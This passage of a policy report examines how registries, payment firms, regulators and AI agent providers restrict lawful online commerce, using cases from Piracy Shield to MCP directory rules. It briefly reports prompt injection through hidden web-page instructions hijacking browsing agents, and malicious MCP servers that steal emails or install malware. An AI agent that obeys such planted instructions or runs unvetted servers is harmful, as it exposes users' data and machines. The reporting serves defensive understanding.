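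The numbers are small, and the targets seem well chosen. A voluntary scheme is also quicker and cheaper than a warrant, which matters when a site is selling dangerous drugs. But a seizure leaves a court file that names the law and the evidence. An owner whose domain name is suspended may have only the registry's terms of service to rely on, and outsiders can't easily check the notifier's judgement. The opioid pilot also let a government agency get names suspended without going to a judge, which seems acceptable for sites selling opioids illegally but much less so for the comic shop.

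### The case for blocking, and the reply

Rights holders' best argument for fast blocking is that a live match loses most of its value within two hours. Notice and takedown may work for a film, but a host that responds the next day is too late to protect a match. According to OONI's summary of a 2023 discussion paper from the EU's intellectual property office, blocking IP addresses may be the only practical option when a host won't cooperate or a pirate service doesn't use domain names. The paper also recommends leaving out addresses known to be shared and blocking only during the event. Spain's blocks are mostly limited to match times, but they clearly include addresses known to be shared.

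The size of the loss is uncertain, with estimates attributed to LaLiga ranging from about €200 million a year to between €600 million and €700 million for the clubs. LaLiga also says, based on its own measurements, that it has reduced piracy of its matches in Spain by as much as 60%, according to TorrentFreak's *DDoS Guard*. Independent research gives some support to the idea that blocking reduces piracy. British studies described in TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* found that blocking only The Pirate Bay did little for legal services because users went elsewhere. When providers blocked many sites, total piracy traffic fell and visits to services such as Netflix rose. Blocking on a large scale can therefore work, but it also leads to more mistakes.

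Cloudflare says it works with rights holders every day to deal with infringement in more precise ways. It mainly objects to blocks that private companies choose without a judge, notice to the affected sites or an effective remedy. Sommese and colleagues add that 76.8% of the IP addresses on the Italian list were in the EU, where rights holders can pursue the operators in court. They suggest that France's earlier system, in which a regulator checked requests, drew few complaints partly because blocks lasted for a fixed time. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocks. These points don't fully solve the problem of live matches, but they suggest that rights holders could block by domain name for a short time and leave shared IP addresses alone.

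Since *Cox v. Sony*, copyright owners have had more reason to want a US blocking law. Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025, one in the House and the Block BEARD Act in the Senate, would let them ask a federal court to order blocks on foreign piracy sites. A critic quoted in Advanced Television's *Site-blocking not the way to combat online piracy* warns that both bills could make providers block whole IP addresses, with little immediate recourse for other sites at the same address. By April 2026 the bills had got no further than talks on a single text. Requiring a court order is an improvement on Piracy Shield, but a judge also approved the Spanish blocks, so a rule against blocking shared addresses would do more to protect the comic shop.

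## How officials press intermediaries and what the law forbids

Italy's and Spain's blocks rest on a statute or a court order, so the owner of a blocked site knows what to challenge. Officials can often get the same result with a letter or phone call to a private firm. This informal pressure to restrict someone else is called jawboning, and the person who loses the service may never learn that an official asked for it.

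### Why a regulated firm takes a hint

Officials have good reasons to talk to companies. The police may warn a host about a threat to a school, and a health agency may tell a shopping site that a medicine is contaminated. The company can check the information and still decline to act, but declining is harder when the official also grants its licence, rates its management or decides whether to investigate it.

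Suppose a bank earns $3,000 a year from the comic shop, and a regulator's examiner remarks that some of the bank's customers look unsavoury. The bank thinks ignoring the remark would add a 1% chance of a bad examination report, which would cost it $1 million in extra controls and delayed plans. The expected cost of $10,000 is more than the shop brings in, so the bank closes the account. The examiner needed no rule against erotic comics, and the bank has no reason to go to court over a customer worth $3,000 a year.

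The shop can't use the First Amendment against the bank, because the amendment restrains governments and not private companies. The shop has to sue the official and show that the remark amounted to coercion.

### From *Bantam Books* to *Vullo*

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to encourage morality in young people. The commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines that it considered objectionable for readers under 18. Max Silverstein & Sons, which supplied Bantam's paperbacks to most of the state, received at least 35 notices. In them, the commission thanked the firm in advance for cooperating and reminded it that the commission could recommend obscenity prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped selling the listed books.

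Four publishers sued, and the state replied that the commission had no power to ban anything and had only given advice. The Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). It reasoned that people do not lightly ignore thinly veiled threats of prosecution, so the wholesaler had not complied voluntarily. The commission had also suppressed the books without any judge finding them obscene.

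*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) applied the same reasoning to card networks. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, had sued Craigslist over its adult advertisements in 2009 and lost. In June 2015 he wrote to Visa and Mastercard, demanding that they stop letting people use their cards to buy advertisements on Backpage, many of which offered prostitution. Both networks complied within days.

Dart had no regulatory power over either company, but his letter cited the federal law against money laundering. His staff also told Visa that the tone of a coming press conference would change if it dropped Backpage. A Visa employee privately called this blackmail, though Visa later said it had not felt threatened. Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, gave Visa's statement little weight, reasoning that an executive would be unlikely to admit to being afraid of a sheriff. The court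 barred Dart from coercing the companies but did not order them to take Backpage back.

Maria Vullo, the official in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), did have power over the firms, because she ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The agency was investigating insurance sold through the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, and some of that insurance broke state law. According to the NRA, after the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other breaches if they stopped insuring gun groups. In April she urged banks and insurers to consider the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other companies later paid $13.3 million in total and agreed to limit their business with the NRA.

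The Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group as harshly as they like, but they may not threaten others with government action to punish or suppress its speech. The insurers' real breaches did not excuse Vullo, because an official can use a valid charge for a forbidden purpose, which makes pretext harder to detect than a lie about the facts.

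Lower courts had already been weighing four factors, which the Supreme Court treated as a useful guide:

1. The official's choice of words and tone.
2. Whether the official has regulatory authority over the firm.
3. Whether the firm perceived a threat.
4. Whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor decides a case, and Dart lost despite having no regulatory authority. But the more direct an official's power over a firm, the less the official needs to say to coerce it.

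The NRA won on the principle but received no compensation from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

### Proving that the official caused the restriction

During the pandemic and around the 2020 election, officials from the White House and several agencies urged social media companies to remove posts that the officials considered false. Missouri, Louisiana and five users sued. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided four weeks after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them bring the case. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the companies.

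Justice Barrett's majority opinion required the plaintiffs to link a particular official to a particular platform's decision about their posts. They also had to show that this was likely to happen again, because they wanted an order covering future conduct. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating, and some had restricted similar posts before many of the contacts took place. An order against the officials might not have changed anything, because the platforms could have kept their policies. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Jill Hines, a health activist whose pages Facebook had restricted, had shown enough to sue. He warned that officials could now get away with subtle coercion.

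Causation was easier to show in Dart's case because Visa and Mastercard had handled Backpage's payments until his letter arrived, whereas the platforms in *Murthy* were already removing posts. An agent provider would be more like those platforms, since it has its own rules about what its agent may buy. If an agent refused to buy a comic a week after an official telephoned the provider, the shopper would have to discover the call and show that the provider's rule would have been different without it. The government makes a similar argument about causation in the ICEBlock case, although there the Attorney General announced her demand on television.

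The speech cases also give little help to businesses that don't deal in speech. A comic shop can invoke them, but a lender or tobacconist usually has to argue that the government denied it a fair procedure or exceeded its legal powers.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served suspected fraudsters. A fraudster who can't collect money from customers' bank accounts has little reason to carry on, so cutting off access through a few banks could stop many schemes. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas. In an early settlement, Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud, including high rates of returned payments.

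Bank regulators were working on the same problem. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had published a list of about 30 kinds of merchant that it associated with high-risk activity, including payday lenders, gun sellers and pornography alongside outright scams. In its guidance, the FDIC told banks that processing payments for risky merchants could expose them to legal trouble and to reputation risk, the danger that the public would think badly of them. Examiners then checked how closely banks watched these customers. Payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, complained that banks were dropping them even where their business was lawful.

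Emails that a House committee published in 2014 support part of the complaint. One FDIC regional director wrote that payday lenders did not deserve any association with banking. The FDIC withdrew its list that July, saying people had misunderstood it, and later told examiners to put any recommendation to close an account in writing.

Internal investigators reached milder conclusions than the committee. In 2015 the Justice Department's office for professional conduct cleared its lawyers of misconduct. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the operation, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But the inspector general found that examiners had not always followed written policy. In a separate inquiry, the same office found that FDIC officials had pushed three banks out of the lawful business of lending against expected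 tax refunds.

The Justice Department told Congress in 2017 that the operation was over and had been misguided. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders, acknowledging that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. Nobody has established how many lawful businesses lost accounts because of examiners, and how many because banks were tired of disputed payments or afraid of the Justice Department. The evidence supports improper pressure in particular cases better than a coordinated plan against whole industries, though the difference may not have mattered much to a bank reading the list.

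### The reversal under the fair-banking order

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331 on fair banking, which condemned "debanking", the denial of financial services to people because of their politics, religion or lawful business. According to Payments Dive, the order required banking regulators to identify debanked customers, and required that those customers get a chance to receive the services they had been denied.

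On 7 April 2026 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, jointly issued a rule removing reputation risk from their supervision. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) connects the rule to the order's concern that reputation risk can serve as a pretext. The agencies may not criticise a bank, formally or informally, because a customer might damage its public image. They also may not encourage a bank to drop someone over political or religious views, protected speech or a lawful business that officials dislike. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) explains that the agencies had never made clear how a bank should measure this risk, and that different people would judge it differently.

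The rule covers negative language in an examination report, a lower rating and a higher capital requirement, among other actions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The definition applies whatever label an examiner uses, so an examiner couldn't avoid it by calling the problem "brand risk". Examiners may still act on risks to a bank's solvency, operations or legal compliance. That exception is necessary, but an examiner who dislikes a customer could use it to raise a money-laundering concern instead, which the customer would find hard to disprove because examination reports are secret.

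The rule binds regulators and leaves banks free to choose their customers. A bank can still refuse the comic shop because it fears embarrassment, as long as no regulator pushed it to. Mastercard, as a private company, can also keep its ban on sales that might harm its brand. The rule does not cover New York's regulators either, so it would not have stopped Vullo from sending her letters. The Federal Reserve, which supervises other banks, proposed a similar rule in February but had not finished it when the two agencies issued theirs.

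The rule is a remedy for the kind of official pressure the payday lenders alleged, but a weak one for what happened to Steam and itch.io, where the demand came from campaigners and card networks.

### Are the FTC's letters jawboning too?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. On 26 March 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the chief executives of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. The FTC said that denying someone service might break the law if it went against the company's own terms or the customer's reasonable expectations, and could lead to an investigation. According to Payments Dive, Ferguson also told Visa and Mastercard that payment networks should not ignore it when their member banks debank people.

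Critics can fairly object that this is official pressure on intermediaries, which is what the administration says it wants to end. Three of the four factors support that objection, because Ferguson has authority over these companies, he mentioned adverse consequences, and he wrote that he abhors debanking. The fourth factor, how the companies took the letters, is less clear. Stripe denied discriminating by political viewpoint, PayPal declined to comment, and Visa and Mastercard did not respond to Payments Dive. Visa had another reason to be careful, because the Justice Department was already pursuing an antitrust case against it.

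Ferguson's letters look lawful as written. *Vullo* forbids threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and Ferguson was asking companies to serve more people. He also relied on their existing legal duty not to deceive customers. Stripe tells customers that it does not discriminate by political affiliation, so it might breach that duty if it did. An official who warns that he will enforce such a promise is doing his ordinary job.

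Their likely effect is harder to defend. They cited no specific infraction, and "reasonable expectations" is nearly as vague as harm to a brand. A processor that drops a harasser or a fraudster now has to consider whether the customer will claim political persecution. Officials also choose whose complaints to pursue. The PayPal letter relied on reports in two publications that Payments Dive calls conservative, and the commission had only two of its usual five members after Trump dismissed two Democrats. Trump himself was suing JPMorgan Chase for $5 billion over closed accounts. Another president could use the same power to protect different customers.

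The comic shop may gain little from any of this. Ferguson quoted the order's words about "lawful business activities", but his letters were mainly about political and religious views.

### The supply-chain designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed the AI company Anthropic to lift restrictions rather than add them. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the department insisted on a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

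On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. That made enforcers of thousands of companies that had no part in the dispute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many of them worried about being associated with the company.

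Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The statute before her concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or maliciously subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that Hegseth had no power to order the wider boycott, and that the officials had retaliated against protected speech.

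Lin also thought the security reason appeared to be a pretext, given its timing and the department's inconsistent conduct. The department's four-page justification was dated 2 March, the first working day after Hegseth had announced the result. Earlier records contained no supply-chain concern, although the department had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. The explanation also changed. On 17 March Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic cannot do that once a model is deployed, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future versions. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

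The government answered that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin pointed to Michael's own justification, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk it posed had grown.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out its reasoning. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department can't use old versions for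 ever. On speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

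The two statutes explain much of the difference, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts disagree on motive, and the timing can't settle the matter because Anthropic's refusal and public criticism came in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view, while Michael's complaints about the press support Lin's. The department may instead have used the label as a bargaining tool, which fits the "very close" email better than either sabotage or punishment does. That would not necessarily be retaliation for speech, but it would still make the stated reason a pretext.

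Both designations remained in dispute in late 2026. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the wider boycott but left the department free to choose another supplier. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the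 executive.

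## How tool registries list and remove tools

The Defense Department pressed Anthropic as a supplier of AI models. Anthropic also runs a directory of outside tools that Claude can use, and OpenAI runs one for ChatGPT. Someone who wants agents to stop using a service could press either company to remove that service from its directory, or seek its removal from the official MCP Registry, a public list that other lists copy.

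Suppose the comic shop sets up an MCP server so that agents can search its catalogue and start an order. The shop wants agents to find the server, and a campaign group wants every list to remove it.

### Getting into the official registry

The Model Context Protocol project launched its registry as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and it was still a preview in July 2026. The registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs its own directory.

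The shop must first prove that it owns the name it wants to publish under. Each name starts with a reversed domain or a GitHub account, so the owner of example.com can publish under com.example. As proof, the Model Context Protocol project accepts a GitHub login, a DNS record for the domain or a check on the website itself. This stops a stranger from publishing under the shop's name, but it doesn't verify what the server does.

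The shop then submits a short file with the server's name, a description and its location. The registry stores this metadata but not the server's code. If users run the server on their own computers, the listing points to the code on a package host such as npm, PyPI or Docker Hub. If the server runs on the shop's machines, the listing gives its network address.

Publishers must also show that they control the package they point to, according to Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026), a copy of the official rules. Before version 1.7.9, the registry skipped this check for container images (programs bundled with what they need to run) whenever the image host was turning away excess requests. A publisher could then claim someone else's image, as OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* explains.

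The registry's listings don't include the definitions that describe each tool to a model. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the listings for all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, covering 72,606 versions, and found no tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had changed hosts but kept the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's agent can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

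### What the official registry removes

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* allowed the registry's maintainers to remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They do not remove buggy servers, duplicates, servers with security flaws or servers that "provide or contain adult content". The comic shop could therefore stay even if the campaign group objected to its comics.

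Two of the policy's examples of illegal content are less clear. One is "obscene content", which a maintainer would have to judge without a court. The other is "hacking tools", which could include software that security testers use lawfully.

In practice the maintainers remove little. They warn users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and rely on package hosts and other lists for closer checks. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) picked 400 npm servers at random from the registry and tried to start each one. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages that every MCP connection needs, and 37.5% never started. Some of the servers that failed may need a setup the test didn't provide, but a strictly enforced rule against broken servers would surely have removed many of them.

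To remove a server, a maintainer changes its status to "deleted". The record stays readable, and maintainers erase it only in extreme cases, such as when the metadata is unlawful. Outsiders can therefore see that a server was removed, whereas Apple's transparency reports don't name removed apps. A publisher who thinks the maintainers made a mistake can open a public issue on GitHub, naming the server and explaining why it should stay.

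Anyone can report a malicious server. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells them to open an issue on GitHub and report the server to the package host. Publishers can't delete their own listings.

### The rules of the two curated directories

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what goes into their directories, and their rules differ from the registry's on almost every point.

| | Official MCP Registry | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
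|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before listing | Ownership of the name and package | Developer's identity, then automated scans or manual review | Automated scan, then a test of every tool for some servers |
| Adult content | Stays if lawful | Barred until age checks are in place | No separate rule, but Anthropic's general usage policy applies |
| Connecting to someone else's service | Allowed without false claims of affiliation | Only with authorisation | Developer must own or control the service, with an exception for plugins |
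| Grounds for removal | Illegal content, malware, spam, broken servers | Any reason | Any reason |
| Notice | Public "deleted" status | Feedback on failed technical checks | None promised |
| Appeal | Public GitHub issue | Yes, to OpenAI | None promised |

OpenAI opened its directory to outside developers in December 2025, and now calls the listed products plugins. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, a plugin must suit users aged 13 to 17, though OpenAI plans to allow adult plugins once it has age verification. The guidelines also ban selling digital goods, so a shop selling downloadable erotic comics would break both rules. A campaign group wouldn't need to ask OpenAI to remove the shop, because the guidelines already bar it from the directory.

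The rule on unofficial connectors affects tools with no adult content. A server that compares prices at several shops without their permission could be very useful to buyers, but OpenAI would refuse to list it, and Anthropic's ownership rule would probably exclude it too. The shops would then have a say over which tools agents can find, even if no court had ruled on whether the price comparison was lawful.

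Anthropic lists servers more readily. It scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it with a "Community" label, which means nobody has reviewed it in depth. Staff then review some of the most useful servers more closely, testing each tool, and mark those that pass as "Verified". Anthropic calls listed servers "connectors" and describes the directory as a level playing field with no preferred connectors. That is only partly true, because the Verified label affects how users find a connector and some of what it can do in Claude.

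Anthropic's directory policy excludes tools that carry out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic gives written permission. A comic shop would therefore need permission for a tool that took payments, even if it sold only children's comics, but not for one that only searched its catalogue. The policy also excludes tools that mainly generate images, video or audio with AI.

Both companies ban advertising, and *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to support the ban. The researchers found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 publicly reachable servers, so the problem is small so far. But only 9.3% of the ads they examined carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and a shopper whose agent summarises the results may not see the label even when there is one.

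### What developers can do about a removal

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) allow the company to reject or remove an app "at any time and for any reason". OpenAI can also end the agreement immediately "to comply with law or government requests". A request need not be a legal order, so an official's phone call could be enough. Anthropic's directory terms also allow removal at any time for any reason, including user complaints, so a campaign group could give Anthropic a listed reason for removal by persuading enough users to complain.

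There is a good case for letting registries remove tools immediately for security reasons and explain afterwards, but it doesn't require a power to remove tools for any reason. Developers can change their servers after the review, and among the registry servers that changed, Kraishan found that half first changed on the day they appeared. OpenAI says it picks up such changes automatically and runs automated checks on eligible updates. A company that finds a server stealing passwords shouldn't have to wait 30 days to remove it.

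OpenAI promises developers more recourse than Anthropic does. If OpenAI rejects or removes a plugin because of its server, tools or interface, it promises to tell the developer which checks failed and lets them fix the problem and resubmit. This promise doesn't clearly cover a removal unrelated to a technical check, such as one that an official requested. Anthropic's policy says it may ask developers to fix problems, but Anthropic doesn't promise notice or an appeal in either the policy or its terms.

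OpenAI's promise doesn't always hold. In *App rejected after a month with no explanation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that their app's status had changed to "Rejected" without any email, and that support staff said they couldn't see the review. One complaint can't show how common this is.

Financial incentives are unlikely to make either company more careful about removals. OpenAI's terms cap its total liability at $100 and send most disputes to arbitration, and Anthropic accepts no liability for a removal. Anthropic also charges nothing for a listing, so it makes no direct profit from the comic shop. Any risk of a penalty is therefore reason enough to drop the shop, unless Anthropic cares about the usefulness of its directory or its reputation for fairness.

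A directory can also make a tool hard to find without removing it. When OpenAI opened submissions, it said ChatGPT might recommend apps that users like, but its terms don't guarantee any particular ranking or visibility. If ChatGPT stopped recommending a shop's tool, the shop might notice only a fall in orders. When itch.io hid adult games from search, their developers could check the search page.

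### How far a removal reaches

Suppose the maintainers of the official registry decide, rightly or wrongly, that the shop's comics are obscene. The removal would spread like this:

1. A maintainer sets the server's status to "deleted".
2. Other lists, which the project calls aggregators, see the change the next time they copy the registry. The project expects them to do so about once an hour.
3. Each aggregator decides whether to drop the server. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests only that they "may prefer" to do so.
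4. Agents and users who search the lists that dropped it no longer find the shop.

The Model Context Protocol registry can't make other lists drop a server it has removed. Under its terms (Model Context Protocol, 2025), publishers place their metadata permanently in the public domain, so anyone may keep a copy. Even aggregators that want to drop the server can be slow to find out about the removal. In a 2025 GitHub discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a developer who worked on Microsoft's NuGet package service asked how quickly aggregators would learn that a dangerous server had been removed.

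None of this shuts down the server. An agent that already has the address sends its requests directly to the shop, not through the registry, so the shopper who connected her agent last week can still buy comics.

If the server is a program that users install, the package host matters more. When npm removes a package, new users can't install it from there, even if the MCP Registry still lists it. People who already have a copy can usually keep running it, although an agent that downloads it each time may stop working. The shop could publish the code elsewhere, but its users would have to find it.

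Removal from Anthropic's directory also doesn't stop a Claude user who knows the server's address from adding it as a "custom connector", which works the same way as a listed one. This doesn't help with a program that exists only as a deleted npm package, because the server must be reachable at an address. Someone who finds tools only by searching the directory may never learn that the server exists. An employee may be unable to add it if her company restricts its agents to an approved private registry.

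ChatGPT users can also create custom connectors in a setting called developer mode. But OpenAI's terms treat these as apps, so OpenAI can remove them for any reason. To close this route, an enforcer would have to persuade the agent provider to block the connector's address. That would be much more effective than changing a public list, and it would stop the shopper who had already connected.

Agents can also reach servers without consulting any current list. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes coding agents that install abandoned servers because the servers' names appeared in the model's training data. Removing a listing doesn't change what a model has already learned. This makes it harder to censor through registries, but also harder to get rid of dangerous software.

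### How many lists there are

Pouryousef and colleagues found 155 candidate directories in November 2026 and used 41 of them in their census. Many of the others were offline, duplicated another list or served a single company. PulseMCP had 21,587 listings, about as many as Kraishan had counted in the official registry in August.

Some marketplaces are larger. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) counted 45,340 listings at MCP World, which the Chinese company Baidu runs, and 30,136 at the Canadian MCP Market. These lists overlap heavily and may include abandoned projects, so the totals can't be added together. Still, a server removed from the official registry can remain on many other lists, some of them outside the jurisdiction that demanded its removal.

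The number of listings is a poor guide to influence. A directory with a few hundred tools that appears inside ChatGPT could matter more to ordinary users than a website that lists 45,000. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports PulseMCP's estimate that local MCP servers were downloaded 67 million times in April 2026, but that figure doesn't show how anyone found them. No public figure gives the share of tool use that passes through each directory, so nobody can say how much business the comic shop would lose if OpenAI's directory left it out.

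### Documented removals and rejections

The best-documented cases involve malicious software. In early 2026, researchers found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. Skills are packages of instructions and code, not MCP servers. Most of the malicious ones delivered a program that steals data from Macs. Later scans found more than 800, about a fifth of the marketplace, according to the security company PolicyLayer. ClawHub removed the 341 skills, which had passed its automated checks.

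MCP users have faced similar attacks. An attacker copied the genuine server of Postmark, an email service, added a line that secretly sent a copy of users' emails to an outside address, and published the altered version on npm under the same name. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* quotes the security firm Koi on the case. Another npm package imitated GitHub's server and sent out details of any computer that installed it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* advises users to treat such a computer as fully compromised and warns that deleting the package may not remove everything it installed. Taking a malicious tool off a list protects future users but does little for people who have already installed it.

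The official registry can't help when attackers distribute tools elsewhere. In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro described two fake servers on GitHub, whose code only GitHub could remove. They claimed to let agents check a user's points on cryptocurrency exchanges, but they installed malware as soon as the agent started them, before it had called any tool. A prompt asking the user to approve each tool call would have come too late. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) reports that the attackers' 23 wallets had taken in about $49,900 since February.

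These cases strongly support more vetting. The security firm OX found no sign that marketplaces had vetted any of 15,465 listed servers, according to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Some of the servers were on expired domains, which a stranger could buy and use to answer agents' requests. But registries could catch these problems with checks such as scanning code and watching for changes of ownership, without judging whether a tool's content is in good taste.

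While collecting source code, Kraishan also found that GitHub had blocked a server's repository under the DMCA, although the server was still in the registry. Whether the copyright complaint was valid is unknown. Another 2,548 listings pointed to repositories that no longer existed, though the owners may have deleted or renamed most of those repositories.

There is no documented case of a tool registry or directory removing a lawful tool because a government, rights holder or campaign demanded it. The official registry is only 15 months old, and few people shop through agents, so campaigners have had little reason to try. The directories' rules also don't require OpenAI or Anthropic to announce removals, and a developer who gets no explanation can't report that an official demanded the removal. A shop that breaks the content rules from the start, as the comic shop would at OpenAI, isn't counted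 as a removal.

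## How agent providers decide what an agent will do

A directory affects which tools an agent can find, and the agent provider decides whether the agent will use them and for what. The provider can enforce that decision in several ways, some of which would give the comic shopper no sign that anyone had made a decision.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

Developers first shape what an agent will do during training, when they reward the model for refusing certain requests and it learns to refuse similar ones. The user sees the refusal but may learn little from it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Newer models give a reason more often.

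Usage policies are the provider's written rules. The provider can put them into hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which can change the agent's behaviour overnight without retraining. Users can usually read the published policy but not the hidden instructions, so they may notice only that the agent won't do something it did last week.

Filters are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it, or check the model's answer or action before it takes effect. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes between refusals that the model writes, canned messages that replace its answer, and error messages. A user who gets an error may think something has broken and try again later.

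Limits on sites and purchases matter only for agents that act. When Anthropic began testing Claude as an agent in the Chrome browser in August 2025, it blocked categories of site including financial services, adult content and pirated material, and required Claude to ask before buying anything. These limits make sense for security, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Anthropic reported that such attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. If an agent can't open the comic shop's site, the shopper at least knows where her purchase stopped.

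An agent provider can hide a shop through ranking, without openly refusing it. When several merchants sell the same product, ChatGPT's ranking takes into account availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the primary seller, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Mass Market Retailers. It also took into account whether the merchant had enabled Instant Checkout, a feature for paying inside ChatGPT. OpenAI expects to personalise these rankings further, according to its *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*. The user sees a normal list of shops and can't tell that one is missing. If her agent buys from the first shop listed, the second loses the sale just as if it had been left out.

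When a provider suspends a user's account, all of her agent's work stops at once. OpenAI's terms of use allow it to suspend or close an account if the user breaks its rules, if it needs to comply with the law, or if the user's activity could cause harm. The user can't log in, and she loses access to her history and any tasks the agent was running. She can appeal, but only to OpenAI. A shop where the agent placed her orders sees only that they have stopped.

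### What OpenAI allows shops to sell

OpenAI publishes unusually specific rules on shopping. Its *Commerce policies*, updated on 29 September 2026, cover product listings and merchants in its shopping features. Merchants that send OpenAI a product feed must agree to its list of prohibited products, most of which at least some American adults can lawfully buy.

| What OpenAI bars | Examples | Lawful for a US adult? |
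|---|---|---|
| Adult content and products | Explicit videos, paid adult subscriptions, sex toys | Generally, unless a court would find the material obscene |
| Gambling | Online casinos, sportsbooks | In some states |
| Drugs and supplements | Cannabis, prescription medicines, weight-loss supplements | Supplements, yes; medicines with a prescription; cannabis only under some states' laws |
| Alcohol, tobacco and nicotine | Wine, cigars, vapes | Yes, from the age of 21 |
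| Weapons | Guns, ammunition, pepper spray, stun guns | Mostly, with conditions that vary by state |
| Hacking products | Spyware, products that teach offensive techniques | Teaching products, generally |
| Fraudulent or stolen goods | Counterfeits, fake IDs, cracked software keys | No |
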